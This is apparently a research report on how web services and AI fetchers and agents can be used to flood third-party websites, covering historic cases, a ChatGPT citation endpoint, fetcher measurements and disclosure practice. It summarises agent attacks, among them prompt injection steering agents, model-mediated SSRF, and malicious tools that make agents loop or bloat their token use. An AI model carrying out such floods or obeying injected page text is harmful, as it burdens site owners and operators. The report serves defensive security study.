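People had been using web services to flood other sites with traffic for more than a decade before the ChatGPT flaw became public. Link previews, online spreadsheets, blogs and a social network's notes fetched any address a user supplied, often with few limits. The evidence includes tests that researchers ran on their own servers and attacks that took real websites offline.

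### Google's link previews and spreadsheets

In August 2011, an Italian penetration tester, someone who looks for security flaws professionally, found two pages on Google's social network Google+ that would download any type of file from any address. One of them produced link previews. The tester, R00T_ATI (2011), wrote in his announcement, *Make requests through Google servers*, that an attacker did not need to log in.

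He tried it on a server he owned by sending many requests at once. According to Help Net Security's *Google servers as a DDoS tool*, his home connection could carry at most 6 megabits a second, but the test produced at least 91, which is at least 15 times as much. One of the two pages revealed his network address to the target, and the other showed only Google's. He published after waiting 19 days for a reply from Google.

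Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, discovered a similar problem by accident in April 2012, when Amazon, which stored his files, emailed him about an unusually large bill. He normally paid about $100 a month, but when he logged in he owed $1,177.76, and the total was rising every hour. He described the incident on his blog, Behind the Enemy Lines, in the archive page *Mechanical Turk changing the defaults* (2012).

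Ipeirotis kept about 250 gigabytes of pictures in Amazon's storage. He listed their addresses in a Google spreadsheet, with a formula that displayed a thumbnail of each picture. To make these thumbnails, Google's Feedfetcher, a program that normally collected news feeds for users, downloaded every picture in full every hour. At 500 kilobytes to 1 megabyte per picture, that is roughly 70 to 140 requests a second. By the time he looked, Amazon had sent out 8.8 terabytes, or about 35 hours of traffic at 250 gigabytes an hour.

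If Google had kept copies, it would have needed to fetch each picture only once. Ipeirotis thought it kept none to protect privacy, because the addresses came from a private document. He also believed that Google normally limited how fast it fetched from any one site, but that the limit did not apply to his pictures because they shared a domain name with the files of many other Amazon customers. Both explanations are plausible, but he inferred them from his logs and Google's public documentation.

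Press coverage understated the scale of the incident. McMillan (2012), in *Oops! Amazon Web Services Customer Unleashes ‘Denial of Money’ Attack -- on Himself*, reported that the spreadsheet contained 25,000 pictures. At the sizes Ipeirotis gave, these would total at most 25 gigabytes, a tenth of what Google was downloading every hour.

Amazon's servers handled the load easily, so the harm was a bill, which Amazon later refunded. Ipeirotis warned that someone could deliberately do the same to another person's site. Each formula he entered caused 24 fetches a day without further action from him, so the request amplification kept growing for as long as the spreadsheet existed.

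### WordPress pingback

In March 2014, attackers used WordPress blogs to flood several websites with traffic. They exploited pingback, a feature that notifies a blog when another site has linked to it. The blog then fetches the linking page to check that the link is there. An attacker can send false notifications to thousands of blogs, all naming a page on the victim's site, and each blog will request that page. Ullrich (2014), in *Wordpress "Pingback" DDoS Attacks*, pointed out that this reflection attack, unlike the others of the time, did not rely on UDP services.

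ITPro's *Wordpress sites used to perform DDoS attacks* describes a site that received hundreds of requests a second. Each contained a random value, which forced the site to rebuild the page instead of sending a stored copy. The hosting company shut the site down for overloading its server, and the owner turned to the security company Sucuri, which traced the requests to ordinary blogs. Threatpost put the number of blogs at 162,000.

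That same week, an attack on the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2014) used more than 42,000 blogs. One reader commented that this might explain a database error they had seen on the site the day before. Another had found their own blog on the list and offered to share its logs, which would show who had sent the false messages.

Sucuri's *WordPress Sites Leveraged in Layer 7 DDoS Campaigns* (2016) describes the largest documented case. About 26,000 blogs together sent one website 10,000 to 11,000 encrypted requests a second, with peaks of almost 20,000. The attack began at 1 p.m. and was still going at midnight. Each blog sent an average of only one request every two and a half seconds, so a firewall that limited requests per address would have let nearly all of them through.

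Pingback provided almost no request amplification. Each message caused one fetch, so the attacker had to send about 10,000 messages a second to produce 10,000 requests a second. Pingback did hide attackers and spread their requests across a huge range of source addresses. WordPress made hiding harder in version 3.9, which began to include the message sender's network address in the label on each fetch. Sucuri thought this had made the technique less popular, but pingback still accounted for 13% of the DDoS attacks on Sucuri's clients, probably because few site owners read those labels.

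Attackers also used Joomla, another publishing system, through a faulty plug-in for displaying maps. SecurityWeek reported several such campaigns against customers of the network company Akamai over three months, and Infosecurity Magazine's *DDoS Attackers Leveraging Joomla Vulnerability* reported more than 150,000 Joomla servers that attackers could use. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, studied websites that sell DDoS attacks and found that some already offered reflection through WordPress and Joomla. Subscriptions to the 15 services they tested started at between $2.50 and about $19 a month. Most customers seem to have preferred older methods, however. Attacks that amplify traffic to fill the victim's connection made up 72% of the total at one large service.

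### Facebook Notes

On 3 March 2014, the independent researcher Chaman Thapa told Facebook about a flaw in Notes, its feature for publishing long posts. Users could include pictures from other websites in their notes. Facebook fetched each picture from its original server and kept a copy, so it should have needed to fetch it only once. But Facebook identified pictures by their full addresses, and Thapa found that it treated the same address with a different meaningless ending as a new picture. SC Magazine's *Researcher reveals how Facebook Notes can be used to DDoS sites* reports that a few notes full of such links sent thousands of requests to his server within seconds.

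In Thapa's largest test, the "picture" was a 13-megabyte PDF. Threatpost reported that 12 of Facebook's servers tried to fetch it about 180,000 times, and that his server sent out 900 megabits a second. In an update reposted by the blog admin-fu (2014), Thapa raised the count to more than 300,000 requests because he had overlooked an older version of Facebook's fetcher that also requested each picture. The traffic was high largely because the file was large. At 900 megabits a second, a server delivers only about nine complete copies of a 13-megabyte file each second, which is not many requests even for a small site.

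Facebook at first misunderstood the report, then accepted that the flaw was real but decided on 11 April not to fix it. It told Thapa that it could not stop attacks on "small consumer grade sites" without "significantly degrading the overall functionality". A spokesperson confirmed the decision to Threatpost.

Facebook did not explain this in detail, but its position has some merit. Two addresses that differ only in their endings often lead to different pictures, such as charts that a website draws on request. Facebook can't tell whether the pictures are the same until it has fetched both, so if it ignored the endings, some notes would show the wrong picture. Speed limits are also hard to set, because Facebook doesn't know in advance how much traffic each site can handle. A large photo-sharing site might receive thousands of legitimate fetches a minute, while a hobbyist's site might fail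 at ten a second. A limit strict enough to protect the hobbyist's site would delay pictures from the photo-sharing site. The owner of a flooded site can also recognise Facebook's fetcher by its label and block it, as an unnamed source told Threatpost.

These points show that Facebook could not have removed the problem completely, but several limits would have reduced it at little cost to users:

- **File type.** Web servers normally state what kind of file they are sending before they send it. Facebook could have stopped each download on learning that the file was a PDF, and no genuine picture would have been lost.
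- **File size.** If Facebook had stopped after 1 megabyte, the same nine fetches a second would have produced about 70 megabits a second instead of 900.
- **Pictures per note.** Few people need hundreds of pictures from one website in a single note. With a cap, an attacker would have to write many more notes, which are easier to notice.
- **Speed.** Facebook could have started slowly with each site and sped up only while the server kept answering promptly, so it would not have needed to know the site's capacity. Because Facebook kept copies, any delay would have affected only the first fetch of each picture.

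Thapa suggested the stricter solution of making users upload their pictures. That would have ended the fetching but also removed a function that Facebook wanted to keep.

Other companies later showed that a fetching feature can work with a download limit. In 2020, researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk compared how messaging apps produce link previews. KnowTechie reports that LinkedIn, Zoom, Slack and Discord limited how much they downloaded, mostly to between 15 and 50 megabytes. But a 15-megabyte limit would have let Thapa's PDF through, so the limit has to be close to what the feature needs. Instagram, which Facebook owned, had no such limit in their tests and downloaded files as large as 2.6 gigabytes, according to Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020). MacRumors' *Link Previews in Popular Messaging Apps May Lead to Security Vulnerabilities* (2020) reported that Facebook again replied that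 the feature was "working as intended". In an email quoted by xyz.am, Facebook said that its servers fetched only a reduced version of each picture.

The social network Mastodon consists of thousands of independent servers, and each one that receives a post fetches the linked page to make its own preview. Chris Partridge reports in *request amplification in mastodon* that his website received 381 requests within two minutes after he posted one link from a small server in 2022. His site sent out 114.7 megabytes in response to a post of about 3 kilobytes, which he calculated as a data amplification factor of 36,704, according to It's FOSS. Spreading the fetches over time can reduce such bursts of requests.

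Mastodon's developers responded by making each server wait a random time of up to a minute before requesting a preview. If 381 requests are spread evenly over a minute, a site receives about six a second, and the previews appear only slightly later. In Quirk's *Mastodon Is DDoSing Me*, a blogger with many followers complained that he had seen no improvement, and the developers agreed that the proper solution was for servers to share previews. They did not consider the problem critical, because an attacker would need followers on thousands of servers, though Quirk objected that ordinary popular accounts already had enough. The delay helps least with the most popular accounts because it does not reduce the number of requests.

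### A scan of 68 services

People discovered these cases one at a time, when they noticed a bill, a flood of traffic or a strange feature. In 2016, Pellegrino and colleagues searched for such problems systematically. They built a scanner called günther and ran it on 68 popular services that accept web addresses from users, such as social networks, office software, developer tools, picture editors, news readers, login services and sites that take screenshots of web pages. Six of the ten most visited websites in the world were among them.

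The scanner has two parts. The tester sends requests containing web addresses to a service, as an ordinary user would. The monitor sets up the web servers at those addresses and records how the service contacts them. By comparing the requests with the monitor's records, the researchers found, for instance, that ten of the 68 services followed redirects to addresses they would have rejected if a user had submitted them directly.

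Pellegrino and colleagues classified what they found in four ways:

- **Flaw.** The service may fail to check addresses, reveal information about other machines, or undermine protections in the user's browser.
- **Behaviour.** The service may, for example, pass on content, store it, run programs contained in a page, or act as an amplifier that increases the number or size of requests.
- **Control.** The attacker may control the destination of a request, its content, or the content of the response.
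- **Target.** The victim may be the user, the service itself or an external server.

One service can have several of these flaws and behaviours at once. The ChatGPT endpoint amplified requests and let an attacker choose which external server received them.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many services had flaws. The introduction gives 52, the list of contributions 54, and the results section 50. The results section also gives the number of unaffected services as only 14, which would leave 54 with flaws. The share of services with flaws is therefore between 74% and 79%. Most of these flaws were unrelated to flooding. The most common flaw, which affected 47 services, let an outsider learn something about another machine, such as whether it was switched on.

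The scanner found only one amplifier. It appears to have been a service that accepted compressed requests and expanded them, which can multiply the amount of data by about 1,000. The researchers also found services that would run programs in the pages they fetched, which an attacker could use to send further requests. There were four of these services according to the paper's text, but seven according to its results table. A browser running such a program can send about 3,000 requests a second.

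The scan found only one amplifier among 68 services, but this is weak evidence that flaws like ChatGPT's were rare, because the scan was not designed to find them. Its published list of tests covers address checks, passing on content, response headers, the ability to run programs, and information leaks. None of the tests submitted a long list of addresses or checked whether a service would fetch the same site without limit. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not carry out any floods. They confirmed by hand that the separate steps of their proposed attacks worked, but did not measure how large a flood any service could have produced.

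The paper recommends eight mitigations. The researchers drew seven from earlier work and the services they tested, and proposed the last, browser blocklists, themselves. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the flooding of a third-party website.

| Mitigation | What the service does | Effect on a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches for suspicious use | Can detect large floods, but only after they start |
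| Wrapping responses | Returns fetched content in a form browsers won't display | None |
| Checking addresses | Rejects unexpected protocols and internal machines, including after redirects | Little, because the victim's address is valid |
| Download headers | Tells browsers not to display fetched content | None |
| Limiting resources | Caps how fast programs in a page can send requests, and how much data it will decompress | Reduces the flood directly |
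| Closing cross-site access | Refuses requests from programs running on other websites | Makes it harder to combine several services |
| Limiting information leaks | Hides whether a fetch worked, or limits the rate of requests | Helps if the service limits the rate |
| Browser blocklists | Refuses to fetch known malicious pages | None |

Developers responded mainly to the kind of flaw they already knew about. Of the eight whose services failed to check addresses properly, six fixed the problem and two did not answer. Five fixed information leaks, but the great majority ignored those reports or never replied. Three developers rejected the reports because they already monitored for abuse, and three others did not regard the leaks as a security risk. Of the four developers whose services undermined browser protections, one closed the service, one partly fixed it, one made a fix that did not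 work, and one relied on monitoring. The paper does not cover what happened to the amplifier.

### What was new in the ChatGPT flaw

The attributions endpoint fetched addresses for people who had not logged in, as Google's link-preview page had. It treated slightly different addresses as separate items and accepted many of them in one submission, as Facebook Notes had. It also let an attacker reflect traffic off other people's machines, as WordPress pingback had.

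The ChatGPT flaw was new mainly in its combination of features. The Google tester had to send many requests, and Thapa needed a Facebook account to write his notes, but anyone could send ChatGPT the whole list in one request. OpenAI could also stop the attack more easily than WordPress could, because OpenAI ran the endpoint itself, whereas WordPress depended on thousands of bloggers to change a setting or update their software.

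The language model contributed little to the flood, since an ordinary program that fetched every link would have sent the same traffic. Evidence of harm is also stronger for the earlier cases than for Flesch's 50-link demonstration. Thapa measured hundreds of thousands of requests, and WordPress attackers took a real site offline.

### Amplification through content delivery networks

Many website owners use a content delivery network (CDN), a network of servers around the world, to defend against traffic floods. In *CDN Tsunami*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) showed that six major CDNs could also amplify floods, because they communicate differently with visitors than with origin servers.

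Visitors can connect to these CDNs through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol for requesting web pages, but the CDNs contact the origin server through the older HTTP/1.1. Every request includes headers, which are lines of information about things like the visitor's browser and language. HTTP/3 saves space by replacing a header that both sides have already stored with a short number. HTTP/1.1 has no such shorthand, so the CDN must write out each header in full. An attacker who refers to a long header many times can send a small request that becomes much larger when the CDN forwards it to the website.

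The researchers tested this on their own server, whose connection they limited to 100 megabits a second. On the three CDNs that let visitors define their own shorthand, they filled that connection while sending less than half a megabit a second, and the data was amplified by a factor of up to about 350. The other three CDNs support only a standard list of common headers, and their amplification factors were 36 to 51.

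In a second attack, the researchers used up the server's connections instead of its bandwidth. HTTP/3 can carry many requests over one connection, but most of the CDNs opened a separate connection to the website for each request, and did so before the whole request had arrived. By sending the rest of each request very slowly, the researchers held more than 300 connections open on a server that allowed 256 at a time. Other visitors waited up to 90 seconds and then got an error. Five of the six CDNs were vulnerable, all except Cloudflare, which waits for the complete request before it contacts the website.

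Lin and colleagues identified 42,330 website addresses that met the conditions for an attack. They counted these from the sites' settings without attacking them, so the number that would fail is unknown. All six companies acknowledged the report, and two of them, Baidu and Tencent, confirmed the flaws, paid small rewards and introduced limits. Tencent's limits include caps on the size of visitor-defined headers and on the number of connections to each website. Both caps leave the CDN's normal service intact, which is further evidence against Facebook's claim that a useful limit must significantly degrade the feature.

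The victim is usually a customer of the CDN, unlike the websites in the ChatGPT case. But none of the six companies checked whether a new customer owned the website they registered, although Cloudflare kept a list of domains it would refuse. An attacker could therefore sign up for a free trial, register someone else's website and direct the amplified traffic at it.

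## Which other features of AI services fetch web pages, and how do they behave today?

AI services now fetch web pages for web searches, long research tasks and agents as well as for citations. In ordinary use, a service usually sends the website one request when a user asks about one page, though xAI's sends about six. Google limits how many pages one request to its page-reading tool can open, and Anthropic lets developers set a limit. Published measurements cover ordinary questions, so they don't show how these services would respond to someone trying to flood a website.

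### Who chooses the address

| Feature | Who chooses the address | What determines the number of fetches |
|---|---|---|
| Link previews and citations | The user who posts a link, or the model that cites a source | The number of links |
| Links to images and files | The user or developer who writes the request | The number of links in the request |
| Page-reading tools | The user, or the model from addresses it has already seen | The addresses in the request, and any cap |
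| Web search | The model, from a search engine's results | How many results the model opens |
| Long research tasks | The model, often by following links that page authors wrote | The limit on pages or time |
| Agents with tools | The model, under the influence of users, tools and page text | When the model decides it has finished, or a limit on steps |

ChatGPT's attributions endpoint belonged in the first row, except that outsiders could write the list of links themselves.

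Developers can often give a model a link to an image or document instead of uploading the file. *Gemini API*, a guide from the vendor CometAPI, reports that Google's Gemini fetches linked files of up to 100 megabytes. Sending one such file would fill a 100-megabit-per-second connection for eight seconds, so the limit protects Google's machines more than it protects a small website.

Google's *URL context* describes a separate tool that reads pages whose addresses appear in a request. The tool accepts up to 20 addresses per request, and *Methodology*, which describes independent tests of it, lists a further limit of 34 megabytes per address. A request with 20 links is much less dangerous than one with the 5,000 Flesch had in mind.

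Anthropic's fetch tool lets Claude open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or a search result. This rule does little against flooding, because an attacker would supply the victim's address. The tool also refuses private addresses and returns an error when requests exceed a rate limit, according to Anthropic's list of error codes. Developers can cap the number of fetches per request, but Anthropic doesn't require them to.

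Web search can cause more fetches than a question about one page. With Google's tools, for example, the model may search first and then open some of the results. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, which analysed about 14,000 conversations, found that Perplexity's Sonar visits about 10 relevant pages per query but cites only three or four. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote 24% of its answers without explicitly fetching anything. An audit of ChatGPT and Claude found that one question can trigger 10 to 40 fetches (Chen, Canini and colleagues, *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026).

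These totals overstate the request amplification for any one victim. Search results normally come from many publishers, so a question that causes 40 fetches may send only one or two to each website.

Long research tasks open far more pages but usually do so slowly. *PatchScout* (2026) describes an experimental program that collects web data on a theme, such as law schools. In 28 runs of about three hours each, it visited 280,000 pages, an average of 10,000 per run. It made 344,588 fetches in total, of which roughly 19% failed. Most failed because the page was missing or the site refused to serve it, and the program did not retry those. It averaged just over one request a second, presumably spread across many websites.

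### How fetchers treated two test websites

Chen and colleagues have studied how these fetchers treat websites in the most detail. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they asked AI services about pages on two websites they had set up. One was behind Cloudflare's content delivery network, with caching turned off so that every request reached their server. The other received requests directly. The results were the same on both sites, except for two kinds of fault that Cloudflare reports differently.

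A typical test page was 2 kilobytes long and contained unguessable codes, so an answer that quoted the right code showed that the service had read the page. Each page's address also contained a label for the service being tested, so the researchers could count its requests in their server's log even if the fetcher did not identify itself. They ran most tests at least three times.

The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were tested in this way. Google's API gave inconsistent results on the test sites, so it was left out of most comparisons. The table shows how many requests reached the server for each question.

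| What the server did | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the page normally | 1 | 1 | 6 (median) |
| Reported an internal error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Reported that it was unavailable and asked for a ten-second wait | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Reported too many requests and asked for a ten-second wait | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Reported that the page was missing or forbidden | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Closed the connection without replying | 3–5 | 1–3 | 6–8 |

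Two of the upper figures are uncertain because an appendix to the study gives lower maximums. It lists four requests instead of eight for OpenAI after an internal error, and seven instead of 14 for xAI when a page was missing or forbidden.

xAI's requests overlapped in time and arrived even when the page loaded normally, so most were not retries. They also looked like visits from unrelated people. The fetcher used the labels of ordinary browsers, and its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 network addresses spread over about 1,260 networks. OpenAI used 235 addresses and Anthropic 47, and both companies' fetchers gave their names. The extra requests matter more for large pages. xAI reads only the first half megabyte of a page but downloads all of it each time, so at six requests per question, a site would send 12 megabytes for one question about a 2-megabyte page.

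OpenAI's retries are a mild form of the problem that Handley and Rescorla described in 2006. An overloaded server often returns errors, and each question about one of its pages then leads to at least three requests instead of one. The number of requests stayed small in these tests, and OpenAI did not retry pages that were missing or forbidden. It is unclear from the server's log whether OpenAI's fetcher retried automatically or the model requested the page again.

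A server can add a Retry-After header to an error message to tell visitors how many seconds to wait before trying again. When the header specified ten seconds, no service waited and then retried. When the error indicated that the server was unavailable, OpenAI retried too soon and xAI sent its usual overlapping requests. Anthropic did not retry at all and so added no load, which makes the finding a fair criticism of OpenAI and xAI but not really of Anthropic.

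When a page redirected the fetchers endlessly, OpenAI's stopped after one redirect and Anthropic's after nine, while xAI's sent overlapping requests that followed dozens.

Chen and colleagues measured how the services behave in ordinary use. They asked about one page at a time, stayed within the services' documented rate limits and caused errors only on their own servers. The results therefore don't show how many fetches a service would make for someone trying to cause as many as possible, or whether the provider would notice. The researchers suggest testing the fetchers' security next, but their example, whether fetchers properly check encrypted connections, has little to do with flooding.

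Both test sites were also new, and fetchers may treat established websites differently. Providers can change their fetchers at any time. For instance, Anthropic ignored an instruction not to store pages until mid-October, when it began to obey it.

### Sharing pages between users

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of the pages they fetch and use them to answer other customers' questions, which reduces the load on websites. In every completed test of the three APIs, a second customer's question about a page caused no new request to the website. OpenAI kept its copies for about 30 minutes, and the other two kept theirs for up to a day or more. If 1,000 people asked OpenAI's service about the same newspaper article within half an hour, the newspaper might receive one request instead of 1,000.

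Consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app reused fetched pages across users, while Gemini reused a page only for the person who had first asked about it. Grok was inconsistent, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time.

Some services also record that a page failed to load and delay requesting it again. OpenAI waited about 25 minutes, while Anthropic did not request the page again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. A service may therefore keep reporting a page as broken after its publisher has fixed it, but the delay also spares a struggling server from repeated requests for the same page.

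Sharing stored copies is less useful against a deliberate flood. A copy of one page doesn't help with requests for other pages on the same site, and the three services differ in which variations of an address they treat as the same page. The tests also didn't cover many requests arriving at once, before the service has a copy to share, because the repeat questions came at least a minute or so after the first.

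Reusing saved copies of pages reduces the load on websites but gives publishers less control. OpenAI and xAI ignored instructions about how long they could reuse a page, and Anthropic ignored most of them. When a copy expired, the APIs downloaded the whole page again, whereas browsers can check whether a page has changed and download it only if it has.

### Growth in fetcher traffic

Cloudflare saw the number of pages that AI assistants fetched to answer people's questions rise more than 15-fold during 2025, according to a company report that Chen and colleagues cite. By mid-2025, such fetches made up about a fifth of the AI bot traffic observed by Fastly, another content delivery network.

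Some of this growth probably reflects a low starting point. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how websites could set conditions and prices for AI agents, reports that Cloudflare attributed 79% of AI crawler requests in July 2025 to training and 17% to search. The remaining 4% or so includes any pages fetched at users' request that Cloudflare counted. Fastly's share is much higher, perhaps because the two companies have different customers and sort bots differently.

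Automated programs now account for more than half of web traffic by two measures. Cloudflare found that they made 57.5% of requests for web pages on its network in June 2026. The security company Imperva, which also counts API requests, put their share above 53% in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Neither company separates AI agents from other programs, so these figures don't show how much of the traffic comes from fetchers.

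A website does more work to serve a page that is not in a cache, so the number of requests can understate the load. Chen and colleagues cite a report from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that AI bots made roughly 35% of page views but over 65% of the most demanding requests. They also describe an experiment in which the share of requests a cache could not answer doubled when AI traffic reached 25% of the total. The Wikimedia figures mainly concern crawlers, which read many obscure pages. Fetchers may cause less work per request when people ask about popular articles, since a cache probably already has a copy.

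### How agents change the problem

The attributions endpoint received a list of links and fetched every one, so the list determined the number of requests. An agent works in a loop in which the model reads the task, calls a tool, reads the result and either continues or stops. The number of requests is not known at the start, and anything the model reads along the way can affect whether it continues.

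A tool connects to the website on the model's behalf. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes the model as an additional layer that makes decisions for that tool. For example, an app's tool may expect the model to supply an event number. If a user persuades the model to supply a web address instead, the tool may fetch it. The paper presents this as a route to server-side request forgery (SSRF) against private systems, but the same method could also send requests to public websites.

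Page authors can also influence an agent through prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 cases of text written to instruct AI systems, about one for every 78,000 addresses. Some of it was defensive, used by site owners against unwanted bots. The paper cites earlier reports of pages apparently designed to confuse, redirect, restrict or detect agents. Redirecting an agent is the closest of these to flooding, but sending it to another page is much easier than making it request that page thousands of times.

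Anthropic's rule against made-up addresses gives limited protection against page authors, because a link from an earlier fetch result counts as part of the conversation and Claude may open it. Developers can reduce this risk with an optional setting that excludes addresses found only in the output of their own tools.

### Who bears the cost of a runaway agent?

Research on resource abuse in agents has focused on the effects on the agent's operator. Five recent studies measured extra text processed, money spent, delays, tool calls, or memory and disk use. These measurements don't show how many requests a third-party website would receive.

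*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the flooding problem. It considers companies that charge customers a subscription and pay for the agent's work themselves. A malicious customer could make an agent keep checking whether a background process had finished, even after the agent had completed the real task. In one test, tool calls rose from five to 200 in all three repetitions, stopping only at the researchers' 200-step limit. The largest increase in API requests was about 94-fold. The agents still passed the checks on their original tasks, so a company that monitored only task success would have missed the problem.

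The repeated calls went to a status service in the test environment, and the company running the agent paid for them. If an agent repeatedly called another organisation's tool, that organisation would receive the extra requests, but Yu and colleagues did not test this. The traffic would also be slow unless many agents ran at once. If the model took four seconds per step, 200 calls would take more than 13 minutes, and most small websites could easily handle one request every four seconds. The attributions endpoint was more dangerous because it started all its fetches at almost the same time.

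*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack by the supplier of a tool. The tool looks normal but leads the agent to call it repeatedly, writing long messages each time, while the agent still finishes the user's task. According to *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the attack can increase the amount of text the model writes up to 658-fold.

Zhang and colleagues studied attacks in which the attacker controls the content that a trusted tool returns. The attacker can return a long page and encourage the agent to ask for the next one. Many agents include all earlier pages whenever they call the model again, and the operator pays for that text each time. If each of *N* tool calls returns *T* tokens, the model processes an additional *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T* tokens. With 20 calls and pages of 2,500 tokens, that is 475,000 additional tokens, although the tool returned only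 50,000.

The most extreme of the 243 test sessions processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call to the model. The most expensive session cost about $3.40, against at most 2.5 cents for a harmless one. These ratios are a poor measure of the load on websites, because the operator's bill grows with the square of the number of calls but the number of fetches does not. In the example with 20 calls, the server that supplies the pages receives only 20 requests, and in this attack the attacker controls that server anyway.

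Two more studies focus on harm to the service itself. *OTora* made agents use up to ten times as many tokens for reasoning and respond far more slowly. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 flaws, spread across 16 of them, that let users exhaust memory or disk space. One agent, for example, never deleted the files it downloaded. Those files come from someone's website, so this kind of flaw could affect a third party, but the study looked for failures in the agent.

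Operators have a financial reason to limit long agent sessions, and a cap on steps or spending would also protect websites. Many tools seem to lack such limits. Zhang and colleagues examined 95 randomly chosen code projects for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect tools to models, and found a safeguard against runaway use in only 17. An app that uses one of the other tools may still have its own limit. Costs are less likely to lead a provider to prevent a flaw like the one in the attributions endpoint, because fetching a page is very cheap if no model has to read much of it.

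### SSRF flaws in open-source software

People sometimes confuse the attributions flaw with CVE-2024-27564, an SSRF flaw. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) explains that CVE-2024-27564 affects an independent open-source project, not OpenAI's service. The two are easy to confuse because the project has "ChatGPT" in its name, both flaws let an outsider choose an address for a server to fetch, and the warnings about them appeared two months apart.

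The two flaws threaten different victims. CVE-2024-27564 could let attackers reach the internal systems and private data of an organisation that had installed the software. According to ThaiCERT, the security company Veriti recorded 10,479 attempts to exploit it in one week, mostly against banks and other financial companies. All came from one network address, averaging about one a minute. These were attempts, not successful break-ins, and they are not evidence that anyone used OpenAI's service to flood a website.

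Other open-source projects have had similar flaws. Tenable's *NextChat Server-Side Request Forgery / Cross-Site Scripting* (2024) describes one in a chat app that was supposed to contact only storage services on an approved list. The app checked addresses incompletely, so attackers could make it contact other servers. Tenable reported the flaw on 18 June 2024, and the developers had released a corrected version by 24 June.

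Tools that connect to models through MCP can also have this weakness. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) gives the example of a tool that converts web pages into plain text for a model, and reports that developers were often slow to respond to problems in such tools. *MCP-38* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that up to 30% of tested MCP tool servers are open to SSRF. That figure is an upper estimate and covers only servers chosen for testing, so the share among all MCP tool servers may be quite different.

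An SSRF flaw does not necessarily allow a flood, since a tool may make only one fetch for each request it receives. If an open-source tool did amplify requests, the abuse would be hard to stop, as with WordPress pingback, because each organisation that runs its own copy would have to install the update.

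## How are these flaws found and reported, and why did the 2025 report go unanswered?

Flesch found the flaw in ChatGPT's attributions endpoint in about ten minutes and gave up on reporting it privately after about a week. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare each had some control over the traffic, but by his account none of them acted before he published. No single explanation accounts for the inaction of all three companies.

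### Finding a flaw by hand

Web browsers include developer tools that list every request a page sends. Flesch was watching this list while using ChatGPT when he noticed the app sending links to the attributions endpoint. On Hacker News he called the flaw "low hanging fruit". He said he was motivated by ego, curiosity and a possible reward, and that he also wanted to see how the maker of a product he used every day would handle a report.

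Flesch had worked in corporate security, so most people would probably need more than ten minutes. But he needed no special equipment or inside knowledge, and someone else could have found the flaw earlier without telling anyone.

Developer tools show what the app sends to the service but not what the service then sends to other websites, so a tester has to observe those requests from the receiving end.

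### Confirming a flaw safely

The tester should direct the requests to a server they own. They can submit one link to a page on that server, check its log, and then submit two or three links to different pages. If each link produces one fetch, the traffic grows with the length of the list, and the tester can stop. Submitting a thousand links would add little to the report and might harm someone.

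The log is better evidence than the service's answer, which can include made-up details, such as the titles the attributions endpoint invented. Putting a distinctive label in each address, as Chen and colleagues did, separates the test's fetches from other visits. The log should also record precise times, which were missing from the lines Flesch published.

A test on one's own server can still affect other people, because the traffic crosses the hosting company's network. Flesch noticed security scanners probing his server after every burst from OpenAI's machines, so other network operators had apparently seen the traffic. A careful tester would warn the hosting company first. Flesch also wrote that he enjoyed making his demonstration more potent, which wasn't necessary for reporting the flaw.

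Small tests, however, provide weak evidence of harm. Flesch acknowledged that the traffic he caused was too light to trigger Microsoft's automatic attack detection. A finder can partly solve this by reporting the measured number of fetches per request and stating that no limit appeared within the tested range. The provider can then check its own code for a limit in a few minutes, without flooding any website.

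### Automated detection

Researchers have begun to automate the search with fuzzing, testing a program with many varied inputs and watching for failures. Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS, the tool that found 36 resource flaws in open-source agents. It first searches an agent's code for operations that store data and works out when the agent deletes that data. A language model then writes requests intended to trigger each operation, such as a request to download a file. The tool keeps rewriting the most promising requests until the agent stops responding or time runs out. Testing one agent required about six hours of processor time and about $44 in model fees. The researchers ran the agents in isolated containers and served the large test files from their own machine, so no outside website received the traffic.

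One of the flaws closely resembles the one in ChatGPT. An agent with more than 80,000 stars on GitHub fetched every address its model listed, including repeats. Luo and colleagues describe a user who asks for one large file 1,000 times in a single chat, until the agent runs out of memory. The website that hosts the file could receive 1,000 requests, but the researchers considered only the damage to the agent's machine. The agent's developers confirmed the flaw.

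AgentDoS would miss a flood that leaves the agent running normally, because it reports a flaw only when the agent stops responding. To detect harm to third parties, a tool would have to count the agent's outgoing requests to each website. AgentDoS also needs the agent's source code, so outsiders can't use it on a hosted service such as ChatGPT. A provider could run something similar on its own code.

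Testing for SSRF does not replace testing for resource flaws. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), an earlier fuzzer called AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 20 open-source agents, including SSRF. When Luo and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on the operations their own tool had identified, it found only three of 38 known resource flaws. It could not judge how much memory or disk space a request might use, so it often reached the flawed code without causing a failure.

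Developers can also look for missing limits without running the software. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public code projects for signs of safeguards against runaway agents, then read a random sample of 95 in full. Only one project in the sample limited spending.

### The legal position of good-faith testers

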